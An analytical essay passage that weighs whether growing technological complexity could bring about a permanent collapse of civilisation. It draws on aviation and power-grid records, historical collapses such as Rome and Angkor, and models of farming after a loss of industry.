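Flying became much safer as airliners gained more computers and air traffic grew, so added complexity does not always make a technology more dangerous. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the worldwide risk of death at 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. At 4.5 billion boardings a year, the first rate would mean almost 13,000 deaths annually and the second about 330. Rates should be compared over several years because a single crash can account for a large share of one year's deaths, as Air India's did in June 2025 with 260.

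The record for electricity is more mixed. Germany's network regulator recorded 21.5 minutes of unplanned interruption per customer in 2006 and 11.7 minutes in 2024, excluding exceptional events such as extreme storms, while solar panels and wind turbines multiplied the number of generators. In the United States, according to the Energy Information Administration, the average customer went without power for about 11 hours in 2024, roughly twice the annual average of the previous decade. Hurricanes caused most of those outages. Excluding major events, the American average has stayed near two hours a year.

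We can learn little about the rarest failures from averages like Germany's. The average customer there loses power for about ten fewer minutes a year than in 2006, and a single 16-hour blackout like Spain's would offset nearly a century of that improvement.

Cloud computing may be getting less reliable. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages since 2020 at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, 19 of them in 2026. That is about seven a year through 2025 and a rate of over 20 a year in 2026. The jump is too large to be chance, but the tracker's maintainers may be recording recent outages more completely, and the companies run far more services than they did in 2020. Settling the matter would require a count of outages per service or per hour of use.

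It is hard to say how much of aviation's gain came from studying accidents, since engines, weather forecasts and pilot training improved too. But aviation is unusually well placed to learn from accidents. There are about 40 million flights a year, so a flaw that causes a crash once in 10 million flights will cause about four crashes a year. Each crash is terrible but leaves the rest of the world's fleet intact, and regulators can then order every airline to fix the flaw.

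Grid engineers had no such series of accidents to study before April 2025. ENTSO-E calls that month's blackout the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe for over 20 years, and says the remedies it recommends are already technically available. Both the blackout and the FAA grounding followed small warnings, but people had only hours or weeks to learn from them. Grid voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30 on the day of the blackout, and the FAA's failed installation came three weeks before the grounding. Aviation's record refutes the general rule that complexity brings danger, but we can learn little from it about a failure of civilisation as a whole, because there would be no series of earlier failures to study.

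### What 80 quiet years can show

L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, says it had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. If there were 3,000 upgrades, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disruption, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none did. Such a record is therefore strong evidence against a risk much above 1 in 1,000, but it is compatible with a smaller risk, and the next upgrade could still ground flights nationwide.

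The same reasoning applies to civilisation, with far fewer trials. Technology has not brought about a global collapse in the 80 or so years since the Second World War. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of 80 quiet years is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7 per cent.

Dividing 3 by the number of years without a catastrophe gives a rough upper limit on the annual risk at 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is about 3.7 per cent, so the record is compatible with a very wide range of risks.

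| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of a collapse in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The 95 per cent means that a world with an annual risk above 3.7 per cent would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 years without a catastrophe. It is not the probability that the risk is below 3.7 per cent. Estimating that probability also requires a judgement, made before looking at the record, of how likely each level of risk is. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher figure modestly, from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. Lowering the limit itself to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

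These limits assume that the system has not changed, but it plainly has. If the yearly risk doubled every 20 years, the present risk could be as high as 7.8 per cent and still fit the record, because most of the uneventful years came when the risk was lower. Amazon began renting out computing in 2006, and if only the 20 years since then resemble the present, the limit rises to about 14 per cent. These figures show how little an uneventful record can rule out, and are not estimates of the risk. If the system has instead become more robust, the limit would be lower.

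### Two opposite mistakes

Survival is also weak evidence of safety because extinction would have left nobody to observe it. Anyone who examines the record will therefore find no human extinction in it, however dangerous the past was. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change estimates of the risk. It matters less for a collapse with survivors, who could remember it.

The reverse mistake is to treat every large outage as a near miss. In an aviation near miss, a small difference, such as a few seconds, would have caused a crash. Microsoft's outage was nowhere near that close to ending civilisation, since electricity and phones kept working. Suppose five independent barriers stand between an ordinary outage and a permanent collapse, and each fails one time in ten. Then one outage in 100,000 gets through all five. We would learn a good deal about the first barrier from watching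 a hundred more outages, but almost nothing about the last three.

The barriers are probably not independent, which could make the true figure much worse. Finding out would require examining the later barriers, which a count of outages does not do. The tracker's 63 cloud outages can even be reassuring evidence, since all four companies recovered every time. By the rule used above, 63 recoveries out of 63 are compatible with a failure to recover in up to about 4.6 per cent of such cases, provided that everything else is also working during the next outage.

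The Iberian blackout deserves more attention than the others because several barriers failed in turn. Voltage control failed first, then the generators' ability to stay connected, then the automatic defences. The separation from the rest of Europe worked, and the grid could still be restarted. Whether the blackout was close to something much worse depends on how well the hydroelectric plants could have restarted the grid if France and Morocco had also lost power. ENTSO-E's recommendations include testing black starts, and a test with the foreign links switched off would be a better way to answer that question than waiting for another blackout.

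## Judging whether a collapse would be permanent

Operators restarted the Iberian grid with hydroelectric plants and help from neighbouring countries. If every country had lost its electricity, factories and food supply at the same time, no neighbour could have helped. Even that collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if people never recovered. The only collapses we can study from beginning to end are those of past societies.

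### When complexity stops paying

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, dig canals and raise armies, all of which take resources to support. Societies usually take the most useful measures first, so later ones tend to bring less benefit for the same resources. Suppose a kingdom digs three canals, and each takes 100 sacks of grain a year to maintain. If the canals add 500, 150 and 80 sacks to the yearly harvest, the kingdom is much better off than with no canals, but it loses 20 sacks a year on the third.

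A society that keeps adding such measures has little in reserve when a drought or an invasion comes. Its members may also gain by breaking away and no longer supporting the rest. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which at this point can be less of a burden for many people than keeping the society going.

Tainter's best-known case is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first. When Rome annexed Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, the state's budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's eastern conquests raised it to 340 million. Once Rome had no more rich neighbours within reach, it had to pay for its armies and officials mainly by taxing farmers. Emperors covered shortfalls by putting less silver in coins. About nine litres of wheat cost half a denarius in the second century, but the official price was 100 denarii by 301. Taxes drove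 some farmers off their land, and many had little reason to defend the empire.

These figures show that the Roman state was in financial trouble, but not that complexity was the main cause. Plagues, civil wars and stronger enemies also raised its costs. The eastern half of the empire was just as complex and lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter later argued that it survived the crisis of the seventh century by simplifying, for example by cutting soldiers' pay and giving them land to farm. If so, a society can become simpler without collapsing. Manheim's argument holds only if modern societies can't do the same.

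### Angkor's canals

The water system of Angkor, in Cambodia, is more like modern infrastructure. By the thirteenth century Angkor was the world's most extensive city, covering about 1,000 square kilometres, and it depended on canals and reservoirs added over centuries. *The demise of Angkor* (Penny, Zachreson and colleagues, 2018) uses archaeological maps to model the system as a network of 1,013 links and 617 nodes, and simulates floods in it.

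In the model, a flood can deepen one channel at a fork. That channel then takes more of the water and erodes further, while the other carries less and fills with silt. All the channels downstream of the silted one also get less water, so they may silt up too. Small floods did little lasting harm, but floods above a certain size caused damage that spread through the network. The damage was worst at the forks nearest the rivers, which roughly fits what archaeologists have found. One real canal took most of a river's flow and cut as much as eight metres into the ground.

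Penny and colleagues suggest that the network might have been more resilient when it was smaller and less interdependent. Comparing the earlier and later networks would show whether complexity was to blame, but they could not do this because later building had hidden or destroyed the earlier layouts. They also had no measurements of how easily the canals eroded, so they tried a wide range of values. Their model does not include repairs.

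A year later, Dan Penny and a different group of colleagues found evidence that the city was already declining when the canals failed. In *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline* (Penny, Hall and colleagues, 2019), they examined mud from the moat around the walled centre. Charcoal, pollen and washed-in soil all suggest that people used the surrounding land less and less from about 1316. By the end of the fourteenth century, swamp plants had overgrown the moat. The deep erosion in the canal probably dates from no earlier than about 1345, although the margin of error runs from 1268 to 1423. So the canals may have failed because the people who maintained them had already left.

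The mud comes from one spot and can't show why people were leaving. Growing sea trade and the ambitions of neighbouring states may have drawn the court towards the Mekong. Angkor never emptied completely, and some researchers think farmers nearby went back to older ways of using the land.

### Do states weaken with age?

If complexity builds up over time and makes societies fragile, older states should be more likely to fall. Marten Scheffer and colleagues tested this on 324 premodern states. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. If states ended only through bad luck, the risk would have been the same at every age.

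Other researchers have found different patterns. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) mentions an earlier study of 42 empires in which age made no difference. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* reports that older states are less likely to become unstable, other things being equal. That isn't a direct contradiction, because a state can go through years of unrest without ending.

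A bigger problem is that the "end" of a state could mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. Researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, planned to record whether each state in the dataset ended through collapse, transformation, conquest or a change of dynasty. Without that information, we can't rule out that the rising risk partly reflects palace coups that had little effect on most people.

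The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States provide more direct evidence of lost resilience. They went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Manheim's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but other causes, such as exhausted soil or growing inequality, could also explain it.

Luke Kemp, who worked on the state-ageing study with Scheffer, attributes collapse mainly to inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he uses the word "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labour and resources. As the rulers take more, elites fight over the spoils and everyone else has less reason to support the state. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived. By one estimate quoted in Resilience, wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters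 of the theoretical maximum.

Kemp's explanation overlaps with Tainter's, because an official who takes more than he contributes is a burden on either account. But Tainter's implies that even a fair society could become too complex to sustain, while Kemp's implies that simplifying the power grid would do little for a society whose rulers were plundering it.

### Why past survivors could carry on

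Tainter and Kemp think that many ordinary people lost little when a state collapsed, and that some became better off. Most of them grew food, so when taxation ended they lost some trade and protection but still had their fields.

Complex societies also tended to return. Anuradhapura was the capital of Sri Lanka for almost 1,500 years before its people left. *From village to state, and back again* describes how later capitals on the island grew and emptied in turn, in a sequence running from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE. These cases are good evidence that a state's collapse is usually not permanent, at least when most people farm and nearby societies still function.

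A modern collapse might have neither advantage. Tainter thought that no modern state could collapse alone, because its neighbours would take it over or prop it up, so the next collapse would be global. Kemp expects it to be far worse than earlier ones because people now depend on distant specialists for almost everything. Only about a quarter of the world's workers farm, and in the United States fewer than 2% do. Many farmers also need diesel, fertiliser and bought seed.

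### Farming without electricity or industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how far harvests would fall if electricity and industry failed worldwide. They list high-altitude nuclear explosions, cyberattacks, an extreme pandemic and a solar storm as possible causes. The first two would be deliberate, so only the pandemic and the solar storm could fit the claim that complexity alone could cause an existential catastrophe. But the effect on farming would be similar in every case.

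They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. Using worldwide data for squares of land about nine kilometres across, they worked out how yields depend on nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then predicted what the same land would produce with less of each.

In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and electric irrigation pumps don't work. After that, they have no machines, fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure supplies the only added nitrogen. With one animal for every five hectares, the manure adds about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, roughly a tenth of what the average hectare of cropland now gets from fertiliser.

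| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses reach 75 per cent in some heavily industrialised farming regions, such as central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser or machinery, they average about 26 per cent.

People could make up for much of a lost harvest by eating crops that now go to animals and biofuel. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat only 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and that most of the rest goes to those two uses. If people ate all of the crops themselves, a 45 per cent fall in the harvest would leave them with about as many calories from crops as they eat now. The predicted losses are close to that level, so fairly small changes in the assumptions could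 make the difference between a monotonous diet and a famine. An earlier study put the fall at 60 per cent, which would leave people 27 per cent short.

Moersdorf and colleagues think their own figures are probably too low. Their method compares farms that exist today, so it treats a German farm that has just lost its tractors like a farm in a similar climate that never had any. Farmers who never had tractors already own hand tools and trained animals, know how to use them, and plant varieties that suit these conditions. Most maize farmers, by contrast, grow hybrids that companies breed for a single good season, and seed saved from these may do badly.

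Replacing tractors with cattle, for example, would be difficult in practice. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, enough to work more than four times its cropland if each worked five hectares. But few cattle today have ever pulled a plough. People would have to train them, make harnesses and move the animals to the right fields before the diesel ran out.

Food would also have to cross borders. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put the yield losses into a model of world trade and found that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports, though they would mostly keep the same trading partners. These results depend on the generous assumption that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes of wheat, eats 70 million and exports 30 million.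 If its yields fell by 30 per cent, it would harvest 70 million tonnes and still export 21 million, leaving its own people 21 million tonnes short. A real government might well ban exports altogether.

The famine's severity would depend on how long repairs took. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled long power cuts in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. They found that fair distribution might prevent famine after a cyberattack on the US grid, but that famine could be widespread if recovery from an electromagnetic pulse took a year. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, but a large transformer currently takes one to two years to make, even when factories are running normally.

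Some backup food sources would fail if the grid did. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could feed itself without farming, largely by growing edible bacteria on natural gas. This requires working factories and pipelines, so it would help after a worldwide crop failure but not after a loss of industry.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) considers only methods that need no industry and concludes that they could feed everyone on Earth several times over. That is encouraging, but it is an estimate of what is possible, and hungry people with no telephones might not organise this food production in time. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the charity ALLFED, is an author of all four loss-of-industry studies described here, so they could share mistaken assumptions.

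None of these models covers what happens after the famine. Even if the harvest fell by 60 per cent, it could feed more than five billion people if they ate all of it and shared it equally. A famine that killed a billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave billions alive to rebuild.

### What would help survivors rebuild

Extinction is the least likely outcome of this kind of collapse. Even if 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people died, 80 million would remain, far more than Henrich's model requires to maintain a difficult skill, provided enough of them still practise it and stay in contact with each other.

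Survivors would have great advantages over the people who built the first civilisations. They would have domesticated crops and animals, and they would know that germs cause disease and that a magnet moving past a wire produces electricity. Cities would be full of steel, copper and aluminium already refined from ore. Printed books last for centuries, though much technical knowledge now exists only on computers and would be out of reach until people could power and repair the machines.

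Survivors could also improvise. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how people could generate electricity by running modified cars on gas from wood. Such a generator could power a clinic or a radio station but not a chip factory, which recovery doesn't require straight away. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a recovered civilisation need not have today's institutions or technologies, as long as it has the capacity for a viable future.

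History gives more reason to expect some stages of recovery than others. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who already had seeds could very probably farm. Cities and states also arose independently more than once. Industry developed from scratch only once, in Britain, and then spread. That doesn't show it was a fluke, because it might have developed elsewhere later if Britain hadn't industrialized first. But a single case gives much less reason for confidence than the repeated invention of farming.

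### What could keep them from recovering

People have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, which would slow a second industrial revolution but probably wouldn't prevent it. This depletion is a common argument against recovery, since early steam engines ran on coal from shallow mines and nobody could drill for oil under the sea with eighteenth-century tools. But some coal still lies near the surface, water can drive machines and generators, and Brazilian ironworks use charcoal today. Reusing scrap metal also takes less energy than smelting ore.

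Lost skills set a stricter time limit. Even if a 25-year-old engineer survives the collapse, first-hand knowledge of how to run a power station may be gone in 50 or 60 years. Later generations could still learn from books, but as the Fogbank case suggests, books leave out things their writers didn't know were important. Restarting industry within a few decades would therefore be much easier than reinventing it after two centuries. Losing the skills still wouldn't make recovery impossible, since the people who first developed them had nobody to learn from either.

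Survivors would also inherit dangerous technology. Spent nuclear fuel in storage pools needs cooling, chemical plants need maintenance, and laboratories keep dangerous germs in freezers. Without electricity or staff, some of these sites would poison the land around them, but they seem unlikely to make the whole world uninhabitable. Nuclear weapons could do much more harm, but if someone used them deliberately, complexity would no longer be the only cause of the catastrophe.

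A new disaster might strike before people had recovered. If recovery takes 500 years and the yearly chance of a severe enough shock is 0.1 per cent, the chance that one arrives in that time is about 39 per cent. The shock would have to be one that can harm people without modern technology, which rules out software faults and solar storms that disable power grids. A large volcanic eruption could still ruin their harvests, and with little trade or stored food they would be less able to cope than people are now.

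A collapse destroys much of the complexity that caused it, so complexity can explain why a society fell without explaining why a simpler society couldn't grow in its place. Anyone arguing that complexity alone could cause an existential catastrophe would also have to identify lasting damage that would prevent recovery, such as exhausted resources or poisoned land.

Repeated collapse is perhaps the best answer. Survivors might rebuild, become too complex and collapse again, each time with fewer easy resources. If each collapse had a 5 per cent chance of being permanent, there would be a slightly better than even chance of a permanent one within 14 collapses. The Pueblo crises fit this pattern, because each recovery was slower than the last. But the survivors of a global collapse would know what had happened to their ancestors and might build differently.

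### The steps that still lack evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI failure to an existential outcome into steps that apply equally well to failures unrelated to AI. The table compares these steps with the available cases and models.

| Step | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fault does serious harm | Many investigated failures | Little |
| The harm spreads widely | Worldwide software outages; a blackout across two countries | A case, or a tested model, in which electricity, food and communications all fail worldwide |
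| People fail to stop it | Long delays in some recoveries | Tests of whether they could restart these systems without outside help |
| A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows | Models of farming after a loss of industry | An estimate of how likely an accident is to cause that loss |
| Survivors never recover | Slower recoveries in a few past societies | A reason why recovery would stay impossible |

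A failure can spread widely without causing a catastrophe. This is easy to overlook because the food models assume that electricity has failed all over the world. They estimate what would follow, but are not evidence that a software fault or a solar storm could cause such a failure. JuanGarcia and colleagues also describe a model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia destroys 3 per cent of the world's industrial infrastructure and output falls by as much as 25 per cent. If an accident destroyed the same factories, shortages might spread in a similar way, but three-quarters of the world's industry would still be working.

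The last step, that the collapse would be permanent, has the least evidence because it is the only one without a smaller known example. No known collapse has permanently prevented people from building a complex society again, and in most of the cases above they had done so within a few centuries. That record can't rule out a permanent collapse, since none of those societies was global or dependent on industry. But most of the reasons given for expecting one are reasons to expect a delayed recovery.

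We also can't get an overall figure by estimating the chance of avoiding each endpoint separately and multiplying. As Sienicki and Sienicki warn, that would be correct only if the outcomes were independent, and there is no reason to expect that. Suppose that, after a global catastrophe, people have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent collapse and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent loss of influence. If no two of these bad outcomes ever occur together, the chance of avoiding all three is 84 per cent. If extinction and loss of influence happen only in worlds where civilisation has also collapsed for good, it is 90 per cent.

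### Dependence that nobody can end

People could also lose their influence over the future without a collapse, if they came to depend permanently on systems they could neither understand nor abandon. Unlike in gradual disempowerment, institutions might still try to serve people but be unable to change the systems that keep everyone alive.

Being unable to abandon a technology isn't enough to make a collapse permanent. People can't give up industrial farming, because yields would fall by a third to a half, but they understand it well enough to change it. Governments can ban a pesticide, farmers can switch crops, and chemists can look for a better way to make fertiliser.

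Not understanding a technology isn't enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every part of their infrastructure. They must be able to set its main objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements under which it runs. A town that doesn't understand its pump software can still control its water supply if it can hire another supplier.

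The combination is more dangerous. For example, one set of programs might run a country's electricity, water and food deliveries, with nobody able to predict what changing them would do. The programs do what their operators ask, within the limits of their design. The government wants to move people out of a drying region, but the programs can't supply the new towns, and every attempt to modify them causes blackouts. If the government switched them off, many people would starve. It still has the legal authority to move people, but no practical way to do it.

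Such dependence would count as existential if it met three further conditions. It would have to be worldwide, or at least leave no country free to develop differently and show the others a way out. It would have to constrain decisions that shape humanity's long-term future, whereas many systems are merely inconvenient. And people would have to have no realistic way left to regain control, even slowly. A country that could replace the programs over 30 years at a cost of 5 per cent of its income, but prefers not to, still has influence over them.

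The hardest condition to meet is that people never regain control, because they would have to remain unable to understand the system forever, even with new tools and AI that could explain it. Permanent collapse is hard to establish for the same reason. Opaque systems can also become easier to abandon as they wear out, because their owners have to replace the parts anyway.

The best argument that people might never escape their dependence on a technology is that some systems work only as a whole. If every shop accepts only one payment network, customers can't leave it one at a time, and each new service that relies on the network makes leaving more expensive. If the cost of leaving always grew faster than people's ability to pay it, each generation would have a good reason to put off the change, and the dependence could last indefinitely even though nobody chose it.

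While a complex system still works, people can test whether they could replace it with something simpler. Engineers could disconnect one of a country's hundred water districts and run it by simpler means for a month. If they succeed, the country has a way to replace the whole system, though converting the other 99 districts may take decades. If they fail, the country learns this while the rest of the system can still supply the district.
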